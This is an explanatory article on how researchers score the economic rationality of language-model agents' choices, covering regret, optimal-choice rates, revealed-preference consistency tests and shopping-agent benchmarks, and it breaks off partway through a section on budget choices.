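# Measuring the Rationality of Language-Model Agents' Choices: What the Scores Capture and Where They Mislead

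## How a language model's choice becomes a rationality score

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. People increasingly use them as agents, which act for somebody as well as answer questions. An agent might book a hotel, split savings between two funds or decide whether a patient needs another test. The person or organisation it chooses for is called the principal.

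Researchers assess how good such choices are with a method borrowed from experimental economics. They offer the model options, record its picks, compare them with those of a rational chooser and report a score. For example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* that GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored higher than people did in a parallel experiment with 347 subjects.

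"Rational" is used here in the economist's sense, which is narrower than the everyday one. A rational chooser picks whatever best serves its objective, even if that objective is foolish.

Most of what follows uses a small invented example in which a model must choose one of three options for its principal. These options are the menu, the set the model may choose from in one decision.

| Option | Payoff | Expected value | Expected utility (square root) | Regret under expected value |
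|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50 for certain | £50 | 7.07 | £10 |
| B | £120 with probability one half, otherwise nothing | £60 | 5.48 | £0 |
| C | £40 for certain | £40 | 6.32 | £20 |

Expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so B, a 50% chance of £120, has an expected value of £60. Expected utility averages how much the chooser values each outcome, using the same weights. Someone who dislikes risk values each extra pound less than the one before, which can be modelled simply by taking the square root of the payoff. B's expected utility is then half of √120, or about 5.5, which is less than the √50, or about 7.1, of the safe £50. Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the option chosen.

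Option C is dominated, meaning another option is better on at least one relevant attribute and worse on none. A dominates C because it pays £10 more with the same certainty. Whether A or B is better depends on how the principal feels about risk, but no one who prefers more money to less should choose C when A is available.

### From prompt to number

The process starts with a prompt, the text the model receives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a plain one that offers two portfolios, gives the expected return and standard deviation (how widely the returns spread) of each, and asks for "A or B only". It ends with the words "I choose Option", so that the next thing the model produces is its choice. A prompt for the menu above could look much the same, with one extra sentence saying that the client wants the highest average payoff.

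Many experimenters leave that sentence out on purpose. Buchanan and Foster asked for the portfolio "you prefer", and Chen and colleagues told the model to find the solutions "that you like most". Such a prompt measures what the model does by default, so the tester has no grounds for marking A or B wrong.

An odd choice could just mean that the model misread the payoffs, so it helps to check that it understood the menu. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo three comprehension questions, such as what return a given split of the money would bring, 25 times each. It answered correctly every time.

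Next, a program has to find the choice in the reply, a step called parsing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the prompt asks the model to wrap its final decision in tags and software looks for the tags. Parsing determines which decisions count toward the score. Buchanan and Foster measured how much probability each model put on the permitted letters. For most models it was at or near 100 percent, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on something else. Chen and colleagues sometimes got refusals, which they left out of the analysis.

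Dropping a few incorrectly formatted replies does little harm if they occur at random, but they may not. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between keeping a small reward and paying to uncover a danger to another agent. As the price rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of correctly formatted replies from one model, Muse Spark 1.1, fell from 72.2 to 3.3 percent. At the highest price, a score based only on those replies would leave out about 97 percent of the model's responses.

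The tester then sets a benchmark, the choice that a rational chooser would have made. For a principal who wants the highest expected value, the benchmark is B, and for one with the square-root utility, it is A. As Malenfant writes, "Instrumental rationality is relative to the specified objective." If the prompt gives no objective, C is the only single choice from this menu that a tester can fault.

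The last step is to combine many decisions into one score, which can be done in quite different ways. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer each, so its basic score is the fraction answered correctly. This is an optimal-choice rate, the share of decisions in which the model picks the best option under a stated objective. An alternative is average regret, which also counts how much worse the chosen option was than the best one. Scores of this sort mark each decision separately and average the marks.

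Chen and colleagues scored the model's decisions in groups of 25. In each group, the model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and a single score measured how consistent the 25 answers were with each other. The researchers repeated this 100 times in each of four domains (risk, time, sharing with another person, and food), so 10,000 decisions yielded 400 scores.

The rule for combining answers can also be more lenient than its name suggests. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models got a perfect 1.000 for "monotonicity", which concerns pairs where one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk. The index counts a pair as passed if the model gives the better portfolio the higher probability, so a model that chose the worse one 49 times in 100 would still pass. Nothing suggests that these models came close to that, but the perfect score does not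 rule it out.

### Correct, or merely consistent

Some scores measure whether the model chose the best option under an objective that the tester supplied. Others measure whether a set of choices is consistent with some single objective. People call both rationality, but a model can easily score high on one and low on the other.

Revealed preference is the tool for checking consistency. It is the ranking of options that an observer infers from what an agent chose when other options were available. An agent that takes A when it could have had B reveals a preference for A over B. Suppose two agents each choose between the example's options two at a time.

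| Menu | Highest expected value | Cautious agent | Cycling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A | B |
| B or C | B | C | C |
| A or C | A | A | A |

If the supplied objective is expected value, the cautious agent gets one of three choices right. Yet its choices are consistent. They reveal the ranking A, then C, then B, which is the same ranking that the square-root utility produces. The agent would therefore serve a risk-averse principal well, even though it does poorly on the objective it was given.

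The cycling agent does better on correctness, getting two out of three choices right. But it prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, and no ranking fits all three preferences. The agents differ only in the first row, so correcting one of the cautious agent's mistakes makes its choices inconsistent.

With a pass mark of 60 percent, the cautious agent passes the consistency test and fails the correctness test, and the cycling agent does the reverse. An agent that gets every question right under one objective is also consistent, as long as no two options tie, because its choices follow the objective's ranking. An agent can be correct but inconsistent only if the pass mark is below 100 percent, it breaks ties in different ways, or the objective changes between questions. When a benchmark's objective changes from the highest average payoff to the safest option, the right answers fit no single ranking,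 so the inconsistency is not an error.

The cautious agent costs the principal £10 of expected value on the first menu and £20 on the second. The cycling agent costs the principal only the £20, but it is open to what economists call a money pump. Suppose it holds B and a trader charges it £1 to swap B for C, £1 to swap C for A, and £1 to swap A for B. If it pays for each swap it prefers, it ends up with B again and £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Buchanan and Foster give this as a reason why a principal should care about cycles even when nobody can say which choice was right.

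Consistency tests have strong theoretical support. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on representation theorems, which prove that choices obey certain rules if and only if some objective could explain them all. For spending under a budget, the rule is the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far a set of choices falls short of it. Because the theorems hold in both directions, once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can show that they are irrational in that sense. Andrews also makes clear that the objective behind consistent choices could be terrible.

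Passing a consistency test also does not show that any reasoning took place, because choices can be consistent without logical thought. Biologists have run the same kind of test on a worm. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* calls consistency "technical rationality" and distinguishes it from "psychological rationality", which concerns logical thought.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a patient's details and then diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The prompts gave no probabilities, so the researchers separately asked each model how likely the illness was. They then worked out which relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the model's choices.

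Given those costs, a rational chooser would have made the same decision as the model in 61 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted the costs to the same decisions. When they instead wrote a set of costs into the prompt, the models followed it only loosely, usually shifting towards it but often stopping short or overshooting. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning effort and in 25 percent with minimal effort.

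### Why test models this way

The practical reason to measure an agent's rationality is that people may delegate choices to it. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that an agent shopping for a user never observes what the user really wants, so it has to go by the prompt, past behaviour and whatever else it can see. They cite a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030. Two years earlier, Raman and colleagues similarly argued that people need a way to assess an agent before trusting it, and to compare different models or styles of prompt.

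Ordinary capability tests don't show whether a model chooses coherently. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model "capable of reasoning need not be a coherent chooser". Unlike a factual question, a trade-off between return and risk has no correct answer until someone's preferences are specified. A tester who doesn't know those preferences can check little besides consistency, which is easy to test. Andrews notes that the test needs no answer key or human feedback, only the model's replies to choice problems that a computer can generate by the thousand.

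A rationality score requires the replies to come, in some meaningful sense, from one decision-maker. A model's choices as a cautious pensioner need not be consistent with its choices as a venture capitalist. Andrews suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions.

### A subject with no memory

A researcher can present the example's menu to a language model a thousand times in separate sessions, and the model will keep nothing from earlier sessions unless someone supplies it. A person who is asked the same question twice remembers the first answer and may repeat it to look consistent.

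The answers can still differ, because chance enters when the model's output becomes text. At each step the model computes a score for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing it is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

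Temperature controls how random the model's choice is. If the letters A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and everything else is negligible, a model at a temperature of 1 picks A about 71 percent of the time, B 26 percent and C 4 percent. At 0.5, A rises to 88 percent and C falls to almost zero. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 100 percent.

These percentages are choice probabilities, or how often a model picks a given option when the same prompt is run many times. A model's "choice" is therefore a probability, whereas with a human subject the experimenter usually sees one pick and has to guess how firm it was. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could get the probabilities of a one-letter answer directly from the scores the model assigns to possible answers, without sampling any replies. For models behind a company's interface,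 they mostly had to sample replies and count them. A thousand replies are enough to estimate a probability of around 70 percent to within about three percentage points.

This method depends on asking each question in a separate session, as Buchanan and Foster did. Chen and colleagues sent their 25 rounds continuously to reduce variation in the replies, so earlier rounds were presumably in the model's context when it answered later ones. Some of the consistency they measured could therefore come from the model following its earlier answers.

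Many replies to the same prompt can amount to a single decision. In an experiment reported in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the model Gemma 4 played a two-player game with payoffs that favoured one action. It answered each of 72 versions of the prompt 40 times, and for 65 of them it gave the same answer every time. For those 65 versions, the last 39 replies show that the answer is stable for that wording, but not how the model would choose from another menu.

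Researchers are losing the ability to set the temperature. Chen and colleagues could set it to 0 for their main results in 2023, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, now lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano and got an error message stating that only the default of 1 was allowed. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for programmers, considers it more dangerous for a model to ignore the setting without an error, because an error at least alerts the user. An experimenter who requests a temperature of 0 and gets no error may be collecting random draws without knowing it.

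## Scoring choices when the objective is given

Once a tester has stated an objective and collected a model's choices, the only step left is to calculate a score. The tester can count the mistakes or add up how far each one falls short of the best option, and these two methods can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Counting errors and counting costs

Suppose a model makes $N$ decisions. In decision $i$ it faces the menu $M_i$ and picks $a_i$, and $v_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under the stated objective. The optimal-choice rate is

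$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[v_i(a_i)=\max_{a\in M_i}v_i(a)\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model picked a best option and 0 if it didn't.

Some of that rate may be luck. A model that picks at random gets half its answers right on menus of two and an eighth on menus of eight. If $g$ is the rate that random picking would reach, the rate corrected for guessing is

$$R_c=\frac{R-g}{1-g}$$

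After the correction for chance, random picking scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1. A raw rate of 90 percent becomes 0.80 if every menu has two options and about 0.89 if every menu has eight, so the correction matters most when comparing tests with menus of different sizes. A model that always takes the first option will also score about 0 if the tester shuffles the options, even though it isn't picking at random.

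Neither rate takes account of how bad a mistake was. Mean regret does:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_{a\in M_i}v_i(a)-v_i(a_i)\right]$$

Mean regret comes in pounds or dollars, which makes it hard to compare a test about toothpaste with a test about washing machines. A tester can fix this by dividing the total regret by the total amount at stake, meaning the gap between the best and worst option in each menu:

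$$S=\frac{\sum_i\left[\max_{a\in M_i}v_i(a)-v_i(a_i)\right]}{\sum_i\left[\max_{a\in M_i}v_i(a)-\min_{a\in M_i}v_i(a)\right]}$$

In the earlier menu of three options, a model that takes the safe £50 for a client who wants the highest expected value loses £10 of the £20 at stake, so $S$ is 50 percent. Picking at random from that menu would also lose £10 on average, so the safe option scores no better than a random choice, even though it would suit a cautious client perfectly.

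A hypothetical example shows how far the scores can disagree. Two agents face the same 100 menus, each with two options. In 99 of the menus, the better option is worth $1 more than the other, and in the last it is worth $50 more. The first agent makes ten mistakes, all on $1 menus. The second makes one mistake, on the $50 menu.

| Score | Ten $1 errors | One $50 error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-choice rate | 90% | 99% |
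| Rate corrected for guessing | 80% | 98% |
| Total regret | $10 | $50 |
| Mean regret | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Regret as a share of the stakes | 6.7% | 33.6% |

A principal who has to pay for the mistakes should hire the first agent, which the optimal-choice rate puts nine points behind.

The last row depends on adding up the losses and the stakes across all menus before dividing. If the tester instead averages the share lost in each menu, the first agent loses 10 percent and the second 1 percent. These averages equal the error rates because, with only two options, any mistake loses everything at stake in that menu.

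Regret also has drawbacks. It can depend on a few rare events. For example, an agent with a 1 percent chance of making a $50 mistake on each decision has about a 37 percent chance of making none in 100 decisions, in which case it will look flawless. The tester also has to know how much better the best option was than the one chosen, whereas an optimal-choice rate only requires knowing which option was best.

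Even in a simple purchase, that can take some judgement. In one case from *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, agents shopped for a gel moisturizer. GPT-5-mini opened the first result, a Naturium product at $19.99, and bought it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash looked at the same product, went back to check others and bought the fifth, a Neutrogena product at $13.45. The benchmark counts the $6.54 difference as GPT-5-mini's loss.

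That figure is right only if the buyer would be equally happy with either moisturizer. It also reflects ending the search too soon rather than choosing badly among the options viewed, since GPT-5-mini never opened the cheaper listing. A tester who counted only the viewed options would put its regret at zero.

Sometimes the difference between two options has no obvious price. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* offers models a three-star New York hotel at $148 a night or a four-star one at $281. The more expensive hotel has a slightly better guest score, 8.2 against 8.0, but the cheaper one has twice as many reviews, so neither dominates the other. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the cheaper hotel regardless of the order in which the two appeared. If the extra star, the location and the other differences are together worth more than $133 to the guest,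 all five models chose wrong.

### STEER and its report cards

STEER, the 2024 benchmark by Raman and colleagues, includes only questions that have a definite answer. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because they cover 14 models from that time, but its design still shows what goes into a broad rationality score.

The researchers went through the economics of decision-making and divided it into small skills, which they call elements, some of which build on others. Each element has its own multiple-choice questions and its own grade, so a user can see where a model fails as well as how often.

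Economics doesn't always supply a right answer to grade against. In economic theory, someone choosing alone should maximise expected utility. When other people are choosing too, the best action depends on what they will do. And mathematicians have proved that no method of combining group members' preferences can have all the properties one would want.

STEER's prompt specifies a particular behaviour when the theory leaves the answer open. The slides *2024 AAAI Rationality Report Cards* (2024) give the example of asking the model for a Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning one that no player could improve on by changing only their own move. This makes the question gradable, but the grade then measures whether the model can find an equilibrium on request, and a model that can do so may not play it when told only to do well.

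The slides leave the scoring rubric to the user, who decides how to combine the grades into a "Rationality Report Card", and this choice can change which model wins. Suppose model X gets 95 percent on calculating expected values and 60 percent on avoiding dominated options, while model Y gets 75 and 85. With equal weights, Y wins by 80 to 77.5. A user who gives three times as much weight to expected values would find X ahead by about 86 to 78. Neither user has made a mistake, but a single published total would not show that the ranking depends on the weights.

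STEER-ME, the 2025 successor, applies the same approach to microeconomics, especially supply and demand. It has 58 elements and uses a language model to generate new questions by adapting handwritten templates to new settings. New questions help because models may have seen the old ones in training. Another 2025 benchmark, Rationality Check, covers theoretical rationality, which concerns thinking, and practical rationality, which concerns action. Only the practical part is about choices in the sense used here.

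### Rational value risk

A multiple-choice question has a known best answer, but when a model writes freely, nobody has a list of everything it could have written, so it is harder to say what it should have chosen. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) extends regret to free writing and argues that a model trained to have the right values can still fail to produce the answers that those values rank highest.

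Qian and He call the shortfall rational value risk. Let $d$ be the way the model produces answers in use, including its temperature and how long it reasons, and let $d^{\circ}$ be a perfectly rational counterpart. If $U(x,y)$ is the expected utility of answer $y$ to question $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the definition is

$$\mathcal{R}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y^{\circ}\sim d^{\circ}}\left[U(x,y^{\circ})\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim d}\left[U(x,y)\right]$$

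This is mean regret with a rational answerer in place of the best option on the menu.

To estimate it, the researchers take $M$ questions, draw $K$ answers to each from both the model and its counterpart, and grade every answer $L$ times. If $u$ is the utility from one grading, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}=\frac{1}{MKL}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(u^{\circ}_{ikl}-u_{ikl}\right)$$

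They also prove a limit on how far off the estimate can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(6/\delta)}{M}}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{KL}}\right)$$

The last term is zero if the grading is exact, as when a program checks a numerical answer. With 1,000 questions, 64 answers to each and 95 percent confidence, the limited number of questions contributes up to 0.098 to the error, and the limited number of answers up to 0.012. Adding questions therefore helps much more than adding answers to the same questions. Repeated grading can't correct a grader's bias.

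The formula requires the expected utility of a rational counterpart to the model, but no such counterpart is available. Qian and He assume that it would always be right on mathematics and programming tasks, so they set its expected utility to 1. Rational value risk on these tasks is therefore one minus the model's accuracy, which is its error rate.

For conversation, they use answers from a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in. A grader model compares each answer with one that people had preferred and scores it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

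Almost every model fell short on almost every task. Qwen2.5-72B, a model with public weights, had a risk of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.885 on MathArena, which uses recent competition problems. On MathArena, GPT-5.2 scored 0.510, GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.414. The margins of error are about ±0.10, so these results don't firmly rank the three.

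Later training helped on the easier tasks. Tülu-3-8B is a small model whose developers released it at several stages of training. After it learned to imitate example answers, its risk on conversations was 0.675. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered this to 0.219, and a final stage of training with checkable rewards lowered it only slightly more, to 0.215. On MathArena, its risk stayed at about 0.99 throughout.

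More computation at the time of answering also lowered risk. Tülu-3-8B's risk on GSM8K fell from 0.858 with no written reasoning to 0.152 with 256 tokens of reasoning, but only to 0.123 with 2,048 tokens.

Qian and He conclude that temperature matters little. That fits two of the three models they tested, but Llama-3.1-8B's risk on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, rose from 0.344 at temperature 0 to 0.530 at temperature 1.

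Some of this probably shouldn't count as irrationality. The formal definition takes the rational counterpart to be the best-performing model that any setting of the weights could produce, so the counterpart may know things the actual model doesn't. A model that can't solve a competition problem lacks capability, and calling it irrational stretches the economist's sense of the word, in which a rational chooser picks the best of the options it has.

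The voting experiments come closer to that sense. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote several answers to each MATH problem and submitted the most common one, its risk fell from 0.451 with two votes to 0.212 with 32. Its weights were the same in both cases, so about 24 points of the shortfall came from how it chose an answer, and a better procedure could recover them without new knowledge.

The conversation scores depend heavily on the grader. Qwen2.5-7B had a risk of 0.034 on one set of conversations when it graded the answers itself and 0.208 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded them. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own responses. If so, a DeepSeek grader might also favour the DeepSeek answers that stand in for perfect rationality, which would make every other model look worse.

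In one test, Qwen2.5-72B graded itself and got a risk of −0.002, slightly better than the supposedly perfect counterpart it was compared with. True regret can't be negative. The margin of error easily includes zero, but the result is a reminder that the counterpart is also a model and may be imperfect.

### Shops where the better product is in plain view

A shopping test can avoid these difficulties, because the tester can put the best option on the page. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight listings in two rows of four. The model sees a screenshot of the page and a prompt to buy, say, a good office lamp for a customer who has no particular requirements and wants whatever would suit a typical person. The model explains its reasoning and adds one product to the cart.

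In the rationality tests, the eight listings differ only in price or only in rating. In some, a single listing is 1, 5 or 10 percent cheaper than the rest, or has a rating 0.1 stars higher. That listing dominates the others, so the tester needs to know only that the customer prefers lower prices or higher ratings. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model bought something else. A model that picked at random would do so 87.5 percent of the time.

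| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated listing four times as often as its predecessor did, even though it hardly ever missed a cheaper one. GPT-4o scored only 18 percent on ratings after the correction for guessing.

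Failure rates and regret can move in opposite directions here, so looking only at the failure rate can mislead. Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1 percent discount in 63.7 percent of trials and lost 0.64 percent of the price on average. It missed a 10 percent discount about half as often, but each miss cost ten times as much, so its average loss rose to 3.25 percent of the price.

The models did much better when the prompt named the requirement. Allouah and colleagues also asked them to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, with only one suitable product on the page. The two GPT models and two Gemini models never failed. GPT-4o therefore followed every explicit instruction in the test. But when the prompt didn't mention ratings, it usually bought one of the seven lower-rated listings instead of the otherwise identical one with the higher rating.

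These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without extended reasoning. The researchers left out reasoning models because they thought customers wouldn't want to wait for the answers. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, includes newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It still reports that a product's position on the page affects what agents buy, and that the effect differs between models.

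When a model failed, Allouah and colleagues read its explanation. Some explanations described all the products as identical, especially when the difference was small. Some identified the better listing, but the model then bought another without giving a reason. Others gave a reason, such as a preference for the "standard price", a difference too small to matter, or a low price that might be a display error or an outdated listing.

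### Could the cheap listing be a bad sign?

The last of those reasons may be a good one. A person who sees seven identical lamps at $20 and an eighth at $18 might wonder what is wrong with the eighth. If a low price is evidence that the lamp is fake, or that the shop will cancel the order, then the cheap lamp may be worse on an attribute that the page doesn't show. In that case it doesn't dominate the others, and passing it over may be sensible.

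Suppose that the lamp is worth $20 to the buyer and a bad listing is worth nothing. The buyer should skip the cheaper listing if they suspect that the extra chance of it being bad exceeds the discount. That means an extra chance of just over 1 percent for a 1 percent discount, or just over 10 percent for a 10 percent discount.

This means that the single-discount test can't show whether turning down a tiny discount is a mistake. A shopper who thought any odd price carried a 2 percent risk that the item was worthless would be right to turn down 1 percent off and accept 5 percent off, and most of the models did fail less often as the discount grew over that range. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 also passed over a 10 percent discount in about a third of trials. To justify that, it would have to think that a lamp at $18 had at least a one in ten chance of being worthless, which is implausible for an ordinary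 shop.

Another version of the test by Allouah and colleagues better shows whether low prices deter the models. They drew a random price for each of the eight listings, so no single listing stood out from a standard price. When the prices were widely spread, the cheapest listing would typically be about 28 percent below the average, a bigger discount than any in the single-discount test. If low prices deterred the models, they should have failed more often here, but none failed more than 6.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed 5 percent of the time.

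So a general distrust of low prices doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 3.5 avoided the single discounted listing. The model may have avoided it because its price differed from the others, or it may have missed a small difference among seven matching numbers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Random prices didn't help every model. When the prices varied by only about 30 cents, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 12.6 percent, more than either did with a single discount of any size. The researchers say that random variation reduces errors, but for these two models that holds only in some of the comparisons. With prices so close together, the cheapest washing machine would be only about 17 cents cheaper than the next on average, so the regret would be tiny.

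The rating tests avoid the objection, because a slightly higher rating is no reason for suspicion. Dismissing a gap of 0.1 stars as noise would at most make a shopper indifferent, and an indifferent model picking at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time. GPT-4o failed 71.7 percent of the time, which isn't far from that and looks more like ignoring the ratings than distrusting them.

Another version of the worry is that cheap products tend to be worse. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real listings from a simulated shop. Agents browsed two different products of the same type, with prices no more than 50 percent apart, and added one to the cart. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, using software that could change the text of a page before the agent saw it.

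When the two products had equal ratings, GPT-5 was 75.5 percentage points more likely to buy the cheaper one, and Llama 4 Maverick was 93.2 points more likely. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the preference for the product that had been cheaper largely disappeared. The agents had therefore been responding to the price itself and not to some other feature of cheap products, and most models favored the cheaper product.

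None of these designs includes an assurance that the low price is genuine. A prompt could state that the shop guarantees every listing and that all eight lamps are identical. If a model still bought a more expensive one, suspicion about the low price would be a very poor explanation.

### What position and praise are worth

To measure the effect of page layout, Allouah and colleagues ran a separate experiment with eight different products in each category. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags. Then they fitted a standard choice model, in which a product's utility is the sum of these features' effects. The model converts utilities into purchase probabilities with the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1. Because the features varied at random, the fitted weights measure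 each feature's causal effect on choice.

All three models in this experiment favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the right. For GPT-4.1, the fitted weights imply that if all eight products were identical, it would pick the top left one about 37 percent of the time and the bottom right one about 4 percent. A model with no position preference would pick each product 12.5 percent of the time.

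This habit is harmless when the products are identical, but it matters when a worse product sits in the favoured spot. The researchers therefore calculated how much a seller could raise a product's price without losing sales after it moved from the bottom row to the top. The increase was 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are somewhat extrapolated, since the experiment rarely doubled a price, but even a fraction of them would be a large premium for a product's position on the page.

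The models also prefer certain positions when they aren't reading screenshots. Given the products as a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The preference can also change between releases of the same model. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

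Promotional tags also had large effects. An "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered the same 10 percent chance to about 8 or 9 percent, depending on the model.

Sellers could also gain from wording alone. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only the product's existing features. A typical rewrite made no clear difference, but a new title for one mouse pad raised its share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points, even though the old title had already mentioned most of the same features.

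Cherep and colleagues measured this kind of influence more systematically. They added a line of text to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter recommended it, and checked how much more often agents bought it. The table gives the increase in percentage points for some of the models, averaged over ten such nudges.

| Chooser | Prices and ratings differ | Ratings equal | Prices and ratings equal |
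|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano bought whichever product it had viewed first about 95 percent of the time, so nothing on the page could make much difference to its choices. Its apparent immunity is therefore not evidence of good judgment.

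Cherep and colleagues take the large effects as evidence of strong bias. But some of the nudges should influence a rational shopper. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item for anyone who wants two, and a notice that a product can't be returned is a drawback. A recommendation from Wirecutter is good evidence of quality if it is true. The Wirecutter line had the largest effect, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had the second largest.

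The largest effects in the table also come from the condition where a mistake would matter least. When price and rating are equal, a model gives up nothing visible by following the nudge, and a slight reason to prefer one product can decide every choice. The first column is more worrying, because there the nudged product could be more expensive or have a lower rating. But we can't tell from the average effect how often a nudge led a model to a worse product, so we can't convert it into regret.

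An agent can be more sensitive to ratings than people are without making an error. Thirty human participants made 50 choices each, and a higher rating made them only 5 percentage points more likely to buy a product, a difference that could have been due to chance. For o4 Mini, the increase was 81.2 points. Cherep and colleagues count this as oversensitivity and note that customer ratings are a poor guide to quality. But an agent that had no other information and always bought the higher-rated product would be perfectly consistent, and its increase would be 100 points.

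Cherep and colleagues gave six models a short customer profile, which greatly changed the models' choices. When the profile said that the customer didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no effect. When it said that the customer valued expert recommendations highly, the models followed the nudge nearly every time, and price and rating had little influence. Even a mild preference could have an all-or-nothing effect, which would be a problem for a customer who wanted experts' opinions weighed against price.

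Instructions were less effective at removing the influence of position. Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore a product's position, which had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row by about a third. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made the models three to six times as sensitive to price, but all three still favored some positions over others.

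## Testing whether choices under a budget are consistent

A tester who doesn't know the principal's objective can't calculate regret, but can still check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other. Testers usually give the model a budget to spend on two goods, then repeat the task at different prices.

A choice under a budget reveals more about a model's preferences than a choice from a short menu, because a model that spends £1 on one basket turns down every other basket that £1 would have bought.

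### Finding a contradiction

Suppose a model has £1 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days.

| | Rice, per kilo | Beans, per kilo | The model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | £0.50 | £1.00 | 0.4 kg of rice, 0.8 kg of beans | £0.50 |
| Day 2 | £1.00 | £0.50 | 1 kg of rice, no beans | £0.80 |

On day 1, the model could have bought day 2's kilo of rice for 50p, with money left over. It bought the mixed basket instead, which reveals a preference for that basket. On day 2, the mixed basket would have cost 80p, but the model spent the whole £1 on rice, which reveals the opposite preference. Either purchase would be reasonable alone, but no fixed ranking of baskets explains both if more food always ranks above less.

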